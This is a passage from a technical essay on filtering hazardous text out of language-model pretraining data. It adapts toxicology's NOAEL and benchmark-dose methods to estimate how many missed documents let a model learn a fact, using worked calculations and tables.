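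In the running example, a filter that catches all 300 target documents in a test could still leave 1,000 in the pretraining data. By the capacity formula, a model ten times larger might require a miss rate below 0.1%, and demonstrating that takes about 3,000 target documents with no misses. If the filter misses six of 300 documents, the estimated miss rate is 2%, with a 95% interval of 0.7% to 4.3%, so between 700 and 4,300 documents could remain.

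Checking the text that the filter kept is even less informative, because target documents are so rare in it. The corpus in the example has about 500 million documents, so the 2,000 missed ones are one in 250,000. Someone who read 10,000 kept documents at random would almost certainly find none. By the rule of three, finding none would be compatible with up to 150,000 missed documents, which is more target documents than the corpus contained before filtering.

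Reading mostly documents that scored just below the cut-off finds more misses for the same effort, but it overlooks any that the classifier confidently scored as harmless.

The labels also have to be more accurate than the filter. If 1% of the documents in the target set don't belong there, a measured miss rate of 1% may be entirely due to labelling mistakes.

Even with perfect labels, these calculations assume that the test documents are a random sample of the target documents in the corpus. They seldom are, because papers and other technical texts are the easiest target documents to collect. A filter may catch a much larger share of those than of target documents elsewhere on the web.

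### Why misses are not random

One reason a filter misses documents is their wording. O'Brien and colleagues drew their keyword list from specialist papers, so it can miss documents that avoid technical terms. A similar list for medicine might include "anticoagulant" and "diuretic". A page about "blood thinners" and "water pills" would get through the filter, however much it explained. So would many pages in other languages, or pages with misspelled technical terms.

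Target material also appears in documents about other subjects. Most of the documents that passed Rathi and Radford's document filter contained some medical text. At least 19% of all the documents in their corpus passed the filter even though more than a tenth of their text was medical. The classifier may have classified these documents correctly, because a document can contain a medical passage without being a medical document.

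A model can learn something from short passages. Rathi and Radford cite GPT-2, which picked up some basic French from occasional short quotations in English documents. But the effect may be small. When Shilov and colleagues removed biology articles from Wikipedia, their 254-million-parameter model predicted biology text about as well as an unfiltered model would with 5% of the training compute. Removing medicine, chemistry and earth science articles as well lowered this only to 4%, so the biology in those articles had added little, at least for a model of this size.

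Copies make the problem worse because a filter classifies identical text the same way every time. If it misses a page that 200 websites have copied, it misses all 200 copies, whereas a filter that missed 2% of pages at random would leave about four. Removing duplicates before training helps, but it may not catch versions with small changes.

Using an existing filter's output to train a better document filter may also reproduce the existing filter's mistakes. Rathi and Radford trained a small, weak classifier and used its labels to train a larger one. The larger classifier outperformed the smaller one when both labelled tokens, but did consistently worse when both labelled whole documents.

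The experiments with Spanish stories and flipped labels used random errors. Roland and colleagues list non-random errors as a question for future research.

### How clustered misses can spare one fact

Suppose that of the 100,000 target documents in the running example, 98,000 are technical articles and 2,000 are forum threads in informal language. The filter misses 0.1% of the articles and 95% of the threads. That leaves 98 articles and 1,900 threads, for an overall miss rate of about 2%. Suppose also that three facts are each stated in 1,000 of the original documents.

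| Where the fact appears | Before filtering | Left if misses are random | Left if misses are clustered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 articles | 1,000 | 20 | 1 |
| 900 articles and 100 threads | 1,000 | 20 | 96 |
| 1,000 threads | 1,000 | 20 | 950 |

The filter has almost eliminated the first fact and barely affected the third. A model would now see the third fact about once every 530 million tokens instead of once every 25 billion. By the capacity formula, a model would need a little over 500 million parameters to learn it at the shorter interval, and 11 billion or more at the longer one. Those sizes are rough, but they differ only because the same 2,000 missed documents are distributed differently.

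The usual test would not reveal this. In a test on 300 technical articles, the filter would have about a 74% chance of catching every one. A random sample of 300 target documents would give roughly the correct average miss rate, 2%, but it would contain only about six forum threads, and the developer would have to notice that nearly all the misses came from those six. Testing each kind of source separately would expose the problem, but only for the kinds the developer thought to include. By the rule of three, each kind also needs its own 300 documents to support a claim of 99% recall.

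When a filter's misses cluster in one kind of document, such as forum threads, the clustering can make the filter more or less effective against a capability that requires many facts. If one essential fact appears only in technical articles, which the filter catches, the model may never learn it, even if it sees every thread about the other facts. But if the threads cover every fact the task requires, the model gets nearly as much exposure to each fact from those threads as it would without a filter.

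## How toxicologists derive a tolerable dose

Few of the experiments so far show a dose at which learning clearly begins. Toxicologists often face the same problem and have changed how they handle it.

### The highest dose with no observed effect

In the older method, toxicologists gave groups of animals different doses of a chemical and compared each group with an untreated control group. The highest tested dose at which they detected no harm is the no-observed-adverse-effect level, or NOAEL. Regulators then set a limit for humans by dividing the NOAEL by uncertainty factors, which allow for differences between animals and people.

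A small or insensitive study can miss a real effect. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Benchmark Dose Technical Guidance* (2012), if none of 10 animals shows any harm, the true rate could still be as high as 31%. The upper limit is 17% with 20 animals and 7% with 50. Researchers who use fewer animals therefore tend to find a higher no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL), which makes the chemical look safer than it would in a larger study.

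The four models that Friedrich and colleagues trained on full-size image collections illustrate this. The share of unsafe outputs was 16.6% with no unsafe training images, 20.6% when 1.2% of the training images were unsafe, 25.5% at 5%, and 26.4% at 9.6%. Suppose someone judged fewer images from the same models, got roughly these rates, and compared each higher dose with 0% using an ordinary significance test at the 5% level, treating every image as independent.

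| Images judged per model | Doses significantly different from 0% | NOAEL |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | None | 9.6% |
| 500 | 5% and 9.6% | 1.2% |
| 10,000 | 1.2%, 5% and 9.6% | None found |

The models are the same in every row, but the weakest test gives the most lenient limit. The first and last rows follow conventions from *Guidance on the use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment*, which More, Bampidis and colleagues (2022) wrote for the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA). If no dose has a significant effect, the highest dose tested becomes the NOAEL. If every dose has a significant effect, the assessor may have to start from the lowest dose tested, even though a smaller dose could also do harm.

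A NOAEL also must be one of the doses the experimenter chose, and it doesn't correspond to any fixed size of effect. According to EPA, the average response at the NOAEL was about 5% to 20% above that of the controls in simulations and re-analyses of animal studies. For yes-or-no outcomes such as tumours, More and colleagues put it close to 10%.

The finding that a filtered model scores no better than chance has the same weakness, because a less sensitive test would have produced the same score even if the filter had left in more hazardous text.

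### Choosing the effect first

In 1984 the statistician Kenny Crump proposed turning the procedure around and choosing the size of the effect first. The method has four steps:

1. Choose the benchmark response (BMR), a small but meaningful increase over the response of the control group.
2. Fit several curves to the responses at all the doses.
3. Find the dose at which the fitted curve reaches the BMR. This is the benchmark dose (BMD).
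4. Calculate a lower confidence limit on that dose, usually at the 95% level. This is the BMDL, and regulators generally use it in place of the NOAEL.

A weak experiment gives a wide confidence interval and therefore a low BMDL. This gives researchers who want to justify a higher limit a reason to run a better study.

The choice of BMR is partly a judgement. EPA recommends always reporting the dose for a 10% effect so that people can compare chemicals. It uses 10% because most animal studies can't detect a much smaller effect, not because it considers a 10% effect acceptable in general. Assessors often use 5% or lower for severe effects, and 1% for studies of human populations, which can be much larger than animal studies.

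The experiment also needs suitable doses. In a simulation that EPA cites, the narrowest intervals came from designs in which two doses had an effect and one of them produced a response near the BMR. The worst design had only one affected group, and its response was far above the BMR. Data-filtering experiments that compare only one filtered model with one unfiltered model resemble that design.

### Extra risk

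For yes-or-no outcomes, toxicologists usually express the effect as extra risk. Let *P*(*d*) be the probability of a response at dose *d*, and *P*(0) the probability with no dose:

extra risk = (*P*(*d*) − *P*(0)) / (1 − *P*(0))

Extra risk is the fraction of subjects that the dose causes to respond, out of those that would not have responded without it. For the model trained on 1.2% unsafe images, it is (20.6 − 16.6) / (100 − 16.6), or 4.8%.

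*Bayesian Model-Averaged Benchmark Dose Analysis Via Reparameterized Quantal-Response Models* (Fang, Piegorsch and colleagues, 2014) uses a study of cumene, an industrial solvent. Researchers exposed groups of 50 mice to 0, 125, 250 or 500 parts per million for two years, and 4, 31, 42 and 46 mice, respectively, developed lung tumours. The tumour rate was 8% in unexposed mice and 62% at 125 parts per million, an extra risk of (62 − 8) / (100 − 8), or 59%. The dose that causes an extra risk of 10% must therefore be well below 125 parts per million, and the estimate of it depends heavily on the shape of the dose-response curve.

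### The families of curves

Three common dose-response curves are the log-logistic, the Weibull and the Hill. In each formula, *P*(0) is the background response, and the assessor fits the other constants to the data.

Log-logistic: *P*(*d*) = *P*(0) + (1 − *P*(0)) / (1 + exp(−*a* − *b* × ln *d*))

Weibull: *P*(*d*) = *P*(0) + (1 − *P*(0)) × (1 − exp(−*c* × *d*^*b*))

Hill: *P*(*d*) = *P*(0) + *E* × *d*^*n* / (*K*^*n* + *d*^*n*)

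In the Hill curve, *E* is the largest increase that any dose can cause, *K* is the dose that causes half that increase, and *n* controls the steepness. The log-logistic curve is a Hill curve in which *E* equals 1 − *P*(0), so every subject responds at a high enough dose. The Weibull curve also rises to 100%, and it is almost straight at low doses when its exponent *b* is 1.

Two curves can give similar results at the tested doses but different results at lower doses. For cumene, a Weibull curve with *b* = 1 drawn through the results for 0 and 125 parts per million reaches 10% extra risk at about 15 parts per million, but a log-logistic curve through the first three results reaches it at about 29 parts per million.

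### Averaging over curves

Assessors used to pick whichever curve fitted best and calculate the BMDL as if that curve were correct. This makes the interval too narrow, because it leaves out the possibility that another curve is the right one. The current EFSA guidance instead recommends Bayesian model averaging, which Minewaki, Ohigashi and Sozu (2024), in *Evaluating marginal likelihood approximations of dose-response relationship models*, set out as a weighted sum:

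*p*(BMD | data) = Σ *p*(BMD | curve *k*, data) × *p*(curve *k* | data)

Each curve gives a probability distribution for the BMD. The assessor weights each distribution by the probability that its curve is correct, given the data, and adds the weighted distributions together. The curves normally start with equal weights, and those that explain the data better gain weight. In the study by Minewaki and colleagues, the median of the combined distribution is the BMD and its 5th percentile is the BMDL.

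An averaged estimate still depends on which curves are included. Das (2016), in *Benchmark Dose Estimation using a Family of Link Functions*, calls averaging a partial solution, because the true curve may not resemble any of them. The weights are also hard to calculate exactly. Minewaki and colleagues compared five approximations on four animal datasets and found that some, including ones used in standard software, were very inaccurate for some of the datasets.

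Small experiments cause further problems. *Bayesian Benchmark Dose Analysis* (Fang, Piegorsch and Barnes, 2014) notes that estimates become unstable when the response rises only slightly with dose, and that EPA's software does not calculate a BMD when the response doesn't rise at all. *A new Bayesian framework for dose response modelling and benchmark dose determination* (Aerts, 2026) reports that using results from earlier studies as a starting point improved the estimate. This could help with training data experiments, most of which have few doses.

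### Why data rarely show a threshold

Toxicologists long treated cancer differently from other harms. They assumed that a single mutation could start a tumour, so even a tiny dose would carry a small risk, roughly proportional to the dose. For most other harms they assumed a threshold, a dose below which the body would suffer no ill effect. The EPA now asks how each chemical acts instead of sorting harms into these two groups.

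Whether a threshold exists is also an open question for language models, where the capacity theory predicts thresholds but most measured curves rise smoothly. An assessor can use the benchmark-dose method without settling this question, because the benchmark dose (BMD) is the dose that causes a chosen effect, whether or not smaller doses cause smaller effects.

Experiments seldom settle whether a threshold exists, because the number of subjects needed rises with the inverse square of the effect size. With a background rate of 16.6%, an experimenter would need to judge about 32,000 independent images at each dose to have an 80% chance of detecting an extra risk of 1%. Detecting an extra risk of 0.1% would take about 3 million images at each dose. Some slopes will be too shallow to distinguish from a flat line, however large the experiment. So an experiment can show that any threshold must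 be below a certain dose, but not that the effect below that dose is exactly zero.

Background responses are one reason to doubt that a threshold exists. If some subjects respond without the chemical, and the chemical acts through the same process that causes those responses, even a small dose adds to that process. This argument may also apply to training data, because models trained with no images labelled unsafe still produce unsafe ones, and a model can learn part of a hazardous skill from harmless text.

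### The method applied to image data

More and colleagues say that the method could reasonably extend beyond toxicology if the response consistently rises or falls with dose and the effect is a change relative to the background. The four full-size image models meet both conditions. Friedrich and colleagues fitted a Hill curve to summarize their results but did not choose a BMR or derive a BMD, so the following calculation illustrates the method but is not an established use of it.

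The extra risk is 4.8% at a dose of 1.2%, 10.7% at 5%, and 11.8% at 9.6%. A BMR of 5% corresponds to an unsafe output rate of 16.6 + 0.05 × 83.4, or 20.8%. That is just above the rate measured at 1.2%, so the BMD should be slightly higher than 1.2%. A BMR of 1% corresponds to a rate of 17.4%, which is lower than the rates measured at all three non-zero doses.

The simplest Hill curve has *n* = 1. Making it pass through the first three points gives two equations, in percentage points above the background:

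4.0 = *E* × 1.2 / (*K* + 1.2)

8.9 = *E* × 5 / (*K* + 5)

The solution is *K* = 3.15 and *E* = 14.5. If *A* is the increase that corresponds to the BMR, the benchmark dose is:

BMD = *K* × *A* / (*E* − *A*)

For 5% extra risk, *A* is 4.17 points and the BMD is 1.27%. For 1% extra risk, *A* is 0.834 points and the BMD is 0.19%. The table compares these results with those from other curves.

| Curve | Dose for 1% extra risk | Dose for 5% | Dose for 10% |
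|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Hill, first three points | 0.19% | 1.27% | 4.3% |
| Hill with adjustable steepness, all four points | 0.35% | 1.25% | 3.9% |
| Log-logistic, first three points | 0.08% | 1.29% | 4.4% |
| Weibull, first three points | 0.08% | 1.29% | 4.4% |
| Straight line from 0% to 1.2%, extended slightly | 0.25% | 1.25% | Not applicable |
| Friedrich and colleagues' own Hill fit | 0.14% | 0.83% | 3.7% |

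For 5% extra risk, the first five rows agree closely because each curve passes through the measured result at 1.2%. For 1% extra risk, the highest estimate is more than four times the lowest. The data therefore show fairly well how much unsafe material causes a 5% effect, but the estimate for 1% depends mostly on the choice of curve.

The fit by Friedrich and colleagues gives a lower dose for 5% extra risk, 0.83%, because it covers all seven of their models. Three of these had a dose of 1.2%, and the fitted curve gives a rate of 21.9% at that dose, almost exactly their average. The least safe of the three trained on only 100,000 images. If the lack of variety in that collection raised the model's rate, 0.83% is too low for the larger collections.

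In the same fit, the half-maximal dose, *K*, is 1.2%. The researchers conclude that ordinary uncurated data already causes half of the possible effect. But *K* is 3.2% for the simple Hill curve and 1.6% for the curve fitted to all four full-size models, so this conclusion also depends on which curve is fitted.

The high-dose result gives some reason to prefer the Hill curves. At 9.6%, the measured rate of unsafe outputs was 26.4%. The simple Hill curve predicts 27.5%, while the log-logistic and Weibull curves predict about 29%. Those two keep climbing because they must eventually reach 100%. In model averaging, this result would lower their weight and so raise the estimated dose for 1% extra risk, even though a measurement at 9.6% is weak evidence about what happens at 0.1%.

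The Weibull curve here has an exponent of 0.58, but toxicologists often require it to be at least 1. The EPA warns that curves without this limit can be improbably steep at low doses. But for training data, a steep rise at low exposure is plausible, because accuracy on facts tends to increase with the logarithm of exposure.

Toxicologists sometimes draw a straight line from a benchmark dose down to zero to get an upper limit on the risk of smaller doses. This works if the true curve bends upwards. The image curve rises steeply and then flattens, so the line underestimates the risk. A line from the 5% dose to zero would predict an extra risk of 2.6% at a dose of 1.2%, but the measured extra risk was 4.8%.

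The additional model trained with 0.6% unsafe images allows a partial check of the curves in the table. On the same 4,000 prompts, its rate was 18.4%, compared with 15.6% for the model trained with no unsafe images, which is an extra risk of 3.2%. The curves predict between 2.2% and 3.9%. The standard error from the number of images alone is about one percentage point, so this result is too imprecise to determine which curve is right.

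### Why the training run is the subject

Each trained model counts as one subject, like one mouse in a feeding study, because all 10,000 of its images come from the same trained parameters. Another run on the same data, with different random starting values and a different order of examples, would give a somewhat different model. Judging more images from one model gives a more precise rate for that model, but doesn't measure how much the rate would vary between runs.

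Toxicologists have the same problem with litters. The pups of a rat given a chemical during pregnancy share a mother and a womb, so ten affected pups from one litter are much weaker evidence than ten from different litters. EPA considers it more rigorous to calculate the proportion of affected pups in each litter and analyse those proportions.

Friedrich and colleagues trained five models on data with no unsafe images and five on data with 1.2%, and tested each on five sets of 10,000 generated images. The average share of unsafe images ranged from 14.5% to 19.3% for the models trained on none, and from 21.6% to 22.0% for the others. The standard deviation among the first five averages was 2.0 percentage points, but chance would have moved each average by only about 0.2 points if the images were independent.

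The reported 95% interval for the models with no unsafe images is 16.7% to 18.8%, which matches what we get by treating all 25 measurements as independent. Treating only the five runs as independent widens the interval to between 15.2% and 20.2%. Even the wider interval lies below the rates at 1.2% unsafe images, so the effect is probably real, but its size is much less certain.

The published results probably contain an error, because the first row and first column of each five-by-five grid hold identical numbers. Leaving them out barely changes the spread between runs. In a separate comparison, two runs with no unsafe images had almost identical rates of 15.6%, so a single repeat can easily make training look more consistent than it is.

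The choice of subject also changes the BMDL. The averages over all the runs are 17.7% and 21.8%, and a straight line between them reaches 1% extra risk at a dose of 0.24%. The BMDL is 0.23% if each of the 250,000 images per dose counts as a subject, and 0.17% if each run does. The lower figure still accounts only for variation between runs, because its calculation assumes a straight line. The fitted curves have no comparable interval because the model with 5% unsafe images was trained only once.

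Each run yields a rate rather than a yes or no, so one could also treat the rate as a continuous measurement. For such data, EPA suggests a BMR equal to a change of one standard deviation among the controls if there is no better basis for choosing one. Here that is 2.0 percentage points, which the straight line reaches at a dose of about 0.6%. But five runs are too few to estimate a standard deviation well, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 5.7 points.

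Getting a firm result at low doses would take a lot of compute. If runs with a small dose vary as much as those with none, an 80% chance of detecting a 1% extra risk would take about 90 runs at each of two doses. The researchers report roughly 120 GPU-hours per run, so the total would be about 22,000 GPU-hours, more than six times the compute budget of their original experiments. Doing 180 runs with a large language model is not feasible, because a single run can cost millions of dollars.

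### How the test changes the benchmark dose

The estimate also depends on what counts as a response. Friedrich and colleagues had four automatic classifiers judge the same images. The last column of the table uses a straight line from zero to 1.2%.

| Classifier | Unsafe outputs at 0% | Unsafe outputs at 1.2% | Extra risk | Dose for 1% extra risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard, the main classifier | 16.6% | 20.6% | 4.8% | 0.25% |
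| ShieldGemma | 19.3% | 22.9% | 4.5% | 0.27% |
| Stable Diffusion Safety Checker | 9.2% | 12.0% | 3.1% | 0.39% |
| LlamaGuard | 9.2% | 11.0% | 2.0% | 0.61% |

Changing the classifier can therefore more than double the benchmark dose. The choice of prompts matters even more, because the whole effect came from prompts meant to elicit unsafe images. On harmless prompts, every model produced unsafe images about 1% of the time, so there is no sign of even a 1% extra risk at the highest dose, 9.6%. Someone who tested only harmless prompts would conclude that this dose was tolerable.

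The control group may not be free of exposure either. The 0% models were trained only on images that LlavaGuard had labelled safe, but at least two of the other three classifiers flagged 1.0% of those images as unsafe. When the researchers removed every image that any of the four had flagged, the rate of unsafe outputs fell from 16.6% to 13.6%. With this stricter control, the extra risk of the model trained on 1.2% unsafe images would be 8.1% instead of 4.8%. The stricter filter also removed about 15% of the collection, which may explain part of the difference. For language models too, an unfiltered or lightly filtered corpus can't provide a true zero dose.

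Extra risk can also fall even as models become less safe overall. After further training on a small set of attractive, all safe images, both models were less safe than before. The model with no unsafe images in pretraining produced unsafe outputs 25.3% of the time, and the model with 1.2% unsafe images did so 26.6% of the time. The extra risk at the 1.2% dose fell to 1.7%, which raised the dose for 1% extra risk from 0.25% to about 0.7%, so unsafe training images appeared less harmful by this measure. Anyone using a benchmark dose therefore also has to check the response at zero dose.

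## A worked estimate of how much hazardous text a filter may miss

To set a target for a filter, a developer has to choose and quantify a dose unit, a response, a benchmark response and a model. The following estimate does this for a harmless invented fact, such as which plant a made-up spice comes from. It illustrates the method and is not a recommendation, because several of its inputs could be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

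### Choosing the dose, the response and the model

The dose is the number of documents the model trains on that state the fact. It has to be reported with the length of the corpus, because the scaling rule applies to frequencies. Batch size doesn't matter much. Gu and colleagues varied it fourfold and found that learning depends on how often a fact appears per token, not per training step.

The response is the share of such facts that the model knows, and the starting point is the 360-million-parameter model of Gaber and colleagues. A logarithmic curve through its accuracy with no exposure (34%) and after about 1,000 exposures (96%) is:

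accuracy = 34% + 9.0 percentage points × ln(*n* + 1)

Here *n* is the number of exposures. At 300 exposures, where the steep part of the measured curve ends, the formula gives 85%. Extra risk removes the questions that the model would have got right anyway:

share of facts known = (85.2 − 34) / (100 − 34) = 78%

Setting the threshold at 300 exposures therefore means accepting a benchmark response of 78%, which is very lenient compared with the 10% that toxicologists often use. But it suits the scaling rule, because Gu and colleagues defined their thresholds by 80% accuracy. The model of interest is 100 times larger, with 36 billion parameters.

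### From 300 exposures to a permitted miss rate

1. The small model trained on 7.2 billion tokens, so 300 exposures come to one every 24 million tokens.
2. With the measured exponent, a model 100 times larger has a threshold frequency 100^1.152, or about 201, times lower.
3. The larger model's threshold is therefore one exposure every 4.8 billion tokens.
4. If it trains on the same 7.2 billion tokens, that is about 1.5 exposures.
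5. If the corpus also grows 100 times, to 720 billion tokens, it is about 150 exposures.

Suppose 2,000 documents in the original corpus state the fact. A filter that misses 2% of them leaves 40, and one that misses 0.1% leaves two. The highest permitted miss rate is the threshold divided by the number of these documents before filtering.

| Model and corpus | Documents before filtering | Left by a 2% miss rate | Threshold | Permitted miss rate |
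|---|---|---|---|---|
| 360 million parameters, 7.2 billion tokens | 2,000 | 40 | 300 | 15% |
| 36 billion parameters, 7.2 billion tokens | 2,000 | 40 | 1.5 | 0.07% |
| 36 billion parameters, 720 billion tokens, no new documents on the fact | 2,000 | 40 | 150 | 7% |
| 36 billion parameters, 720 billion tokens, same mix of text | 200,000 | 4,000 | 150 | 0.07% |

A 2% miss rate is safe for the small model by a wide margin. It is safe for the large model only if the added text doesn't contain the fact. Otherwise the fact appears in its training data about 27 times as often as the threshold allows, and even a 0.1% miss rate is slightly too high. The second and fourth rows permit the same miss rate because the fact has the same frequency in both corpora. The fourth row is the realistic one, since no developer would train a 36-billion-parameter model on 7.2 billion tokens.

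Exposures also come in whole numbers, so a fact crosses a threshold of 1.5 only if at least two documents containing it get past the filter. If misses are random and the filter leaves an average of 1.5 documents per fact, about 22% of facts disappear and 44% survive in two or more documents. To keep that last share under 5%, the average has to fall to about 0.36 documents, which means a miss rate of 0.018%. Chance matters much less with a threshold of 150 exposures.

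A developer would also have to show that the filter meets the target. By the rule of three, showing a miss rate of at most 0.07% would take about 4,000 test documents with no misses.

### From one fact to a capability

A capability requires many facts. If the model must learn *k* facts, and learns each independently with probability *p*, it learns them all with probability *p*^*k*.

| Chance of knowing each fact | 5 facts | 10 facts | 20 facts | 50 facts |
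|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% | 0.0001% | Almost zero |
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 1.2% | 0.001% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% | 8% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% | 61% |

The same expression appears in theories of how skills combine. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) treats skills as points in a network and derives a lower bound of *γ*^*m* on accuracy for tasks that need *m* skills of the same level, where *γ* is the chance that a skill belongs to the network's largest connected part. Accuracy rises more smoothly on tasks that mix skills of different levels.

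*Position* (2025), which argues that AI evaluations need a theory of capability, describes a model from educational testing in which a person can solve a problem only if they have every required skill, and even then slips with probability *s*. Correcting for these careless errors makes the chance of success (1 − *s*) × *p*^*k*. Slips probably reduce the risk from an AI system less than they reduce an exam score, because a user can ask again.

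With the logarithmic curve, *p*^*k* can be turned back into a dose. Suppose the benchmark response is a 10% chance of knowing every fact.

| Facts needed | Required chance of knowing each | Exposures per fact, 360-million-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1 |
| 5 | 63% | 100 |
| 10 | 79% | 340 |
| 20 | 89% | 700 |

For 50 facts the required chance is 95.5%, which the small model doesn't reach even at 1,000 exposures. So if the facts were independent, a filter meant to keep a model from learning a long procedure could leave in several hundred times as many documents per fact as one meant to keep it from learning a single fact.

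The figure of one exposure is the least reliable in the table because it comes from the lowest part of an approximate curve. A straight line from zero to 300 exposures would give 39 instead. The curve that Christoph and colleagues fitted to Wikipedia facts is more consistent with one exposure than with 39, since it gives an extra risk of 6% to 8% after a single encounter.

### When the facts are not independent

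Assuming independence favors the developer. The next table keeps the chance of knowing each fact at 80% and the number of facts at 20, and varies only how the facts relate to one another.

| Assumption | Chance of having the capability |
|---|---|
| All 20 facts needed, each learned independently | 1.2% |
| The model can infer a missing fact half the time | 12% |
| Any 18 of the 20 are enough | 21% |
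| Harmless text teaches 15 of the 20 | 33% |
| The model learns the facts in four groups of five | 41% |
| Any 16 of the 20 are enough | 63% |
| The model learns all 20 together or none | 80% |

A model's recall of many facts can rise together because the facts share a threshold, as in the biography experiments. A developer near that threshold doesn't know which side the model is on. Suppose *p* is equally likely to be 99% or 61%. The average is still 80%, but the chance of knowing all 20 facts is 41%, nearly all of it from the first case. Using the average in *p*^*k* would put that chance at only 1.2%.

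Some facts are harder to learn than others, which may instead increase the amount of text a filter can miss. Just above the threshold, Gu and colleagues' 410-million-parameter model knew about three-quarters of the universities, employers, majors and birth cities in the biographies it had trained on, but only about half of the birth dates. A date combines a day, a month and a year, and the model has to get every part right. A model might therefore learn the rest of a procedure but still lack one exact figure that the procedure depends on. The procedure would then be unusable unless an approximate figure will do or the user can look up the exact one.

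A model also needs fewer exposures to learn a fact when it already has related knowledge. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) fine-tuned a model on the identifier codes of 800 medical terms. On average, the model took 2.9 passes through the data to learn a code it already had latent knowledge of, and 11.4 passes to learn one it didn't. If a similar ratio held in pretraining, a model that had picked up hints of a fact from related science would need about a quarter as many exposures to learn it.

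### Which inputs matter most

The baseline is the realistic case, with 36 billion parameters, 720 billion tokens, the same mix of text, and one fact. Its permitted miss rate is 0.074%. Each row changes only one input, and the rows are ordered from largest effect to smallest.

| Input changed | Permitted miss rate | Compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Size exponent of 3.2 instead of 1.152 | 0.000006% | 14,000 times lower |
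| Benchmark response of 10% instead of 78% | 0.0003% | 280 times lower |
| Rarer fact: 1,000 documents in 500 billion tokens | 10% | 140 times higher |
| No new documents on the fact in the added text | 7.4% | 100 times higher |
| Fact appears only in the kind of document the filter misses | 0.0016% | 48 times lower |
| Size exponent of 0.35 | 3.0% | 40 times higher |
| Starting frequency from the biography experiments | 0.005% | 14 times lower |
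| Model already has related knowledge | 0.019% | 4 times lower |
| Only a third of the counted documents state the fact | 0.22% | 3 times higher |
| 10% chance of knowing 20 independent facts | 0.17% | 2 times higher |
| Size exponent of 1.283, as the capacity theory predicts | 0.04% | 2 times lower |

The estimate raises 100 to the power of the size exponent, so that exponent comes first. Both the lowest and highest values for it come from Smith and colleagues' study of academic references. They fitted a curve to the quality of a model's references, in which a tenfold increase in model size counts for 1.48 units and a tenfold increase in the number of papers on a topic counts for 0.46. A model ten times larger could therefore reach the same quality on a topic with about 1,600 (10^3.2) times fewer papers.

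That overstates the effect for a single fact, because additional papers on a topic mostly bring new facts and only partly repeat old ones. If a tenfold increase in papers made each fact just 2.3 times as common, the exponent would fall to 1.152. The low value, 0.35, is the rate at which the median citation count of correctly recalled papers fell as models grew. It understates the effect, because models tend to list famous papers. Neither extreme is a good estimate, and the published evidence doesn't determine the exponent precisely for models of this size.

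The choice of response has the second-largest effect, which the table understates. The next-to-last row shows little effect only because its two changes nearly cancel out. The stricter 10% benchmark lowers the tolerable dose, and requiring 20 independent facts raises it again. If the model learned those facts all together, the permitted miss rate would be 0.0003%, the same as for a single fact.

The wording of a question can matter as much as the number of exposures. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, the models that failed when asked for capitals in list form could complete 98% of plain statements about the same capitals.

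*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) measured a different response, belief, by fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 40 false facts. The model's belief rate was 8% with one document per fact, 28% with 100 and 32% with 500. Even 500 documents per fact would therefore count as harmless under a benchmark of 78%, while a benchmark of 10% would put the limit somewhere between one and 100.

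The starting frequency may also be unreliable, because Gaber and colleagues concentrated their exposures in a short training run. The formula implies that a model needs about 150 billion parameters to learn a fact appearing once every 25 billion tokens if the starting point is their 300 exposures in 7.2 billion tokens. It gave only 11 billion to 16 billion parameters when the starting point was the biography experiments.

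A skill could need an entirely different starting point. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, models with 163 million parameters never learned the correct method for comparing two entities when worked examples made up 0.01% of the training data. Gu and colleagues' models, however, learned to find the largest of 30 numbers from a similar or smaller share.

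A developer can reduce some of these uncertainties without training a model. They can search the corpus to see how common a fact is and whether new text adds to it, and test the filter separately on each kind of source to see where it fails. Estimating the size exponent and the low end of the response curve requires training runs.

### The experiment that would replace the assumptions

The basic design would plant invented facts at known doses in models of several sizes, with repeated runs. It should use many doses. COT (2026), a UK advisory committee on toxicity, recommends that future studies use multiple dose levels instead of large numbers of animals in a few groups. *Standardizing Benchmark Dose Calculations to Improve Science-Based Decisions in Human Health Assessments* found that datasets with successful curve fits tended to have more dose groups and fewer animals in each. This pattern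 is partly an artefact, because a bad fit is harder to detect when groups are small.

In the same study, most warnings on otherwise successful fits arose because the benchmark dose was less than a third of the lowest dose tested, which suggests including a very low dose. The tolerable dose for a small model could be anywhere from one exposure to 700, so a first round might use 0, 1, 3, 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 exposures.

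A second round would then concentrate on doses where the response changes. If the first round put the benchmark dose near 100, the second could use 40, 60, 80, 100, 150 and 200. The most efficient doses depend on the curve being estimated, so researchers often use evenly spaced doses instead. Holland-Letz and Kopp-Schneider (2026), in *Simple, robust and near optimal designs*, propose four compromises for log-logistic curves that need only rough prior knowledge.

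A single training run can test all these doses. Bordt and Pawelczyk reproduced the results of five earlier studies in one run, so one model can be trained on hundreds of invented facts at each dose. The experimenter should fix the exact number of exposures for each fact. When Gaber and colleagues inserted documents at random, the number of exposures for facts meant to have 20 varied with a standard deviation of five. At an average of two exposures, random insertion would leave 14% of the facts with none.

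The amount of surrounding target text has to vary between runs, because each model can be trained with only one amount. The experimenter could let a real filter's misses through at rates of, say, 0.1%, 1% and 10% in a harmless field such as medicine, and plant the invented facts in that field. The rest of the corpus should stay the same, as it did when Shilov and colleagues added increasing amounts of Spanish to a fixed set of English stories. A further set of small models would train on four times as much text, half with the same mix and half with no new target documents. This would test directly whether the number of target documents or their share of the corpus sets the limit.

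Repeated training runs matter most near the threshold. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) reports ten runs of the same small network on a set of skills that differed in frequency. One run learned the fourth most common skill but not the third, and another failed to learn the second. Final scores on the third skill ranged from 0 to 0.92, where 1 is full mastery. Results from Gu and colleagues' 70-million-parameter models varied less, with a standard deviation of about three percentage points over three runs, but those results are averages over hundreds of thousands of facts.

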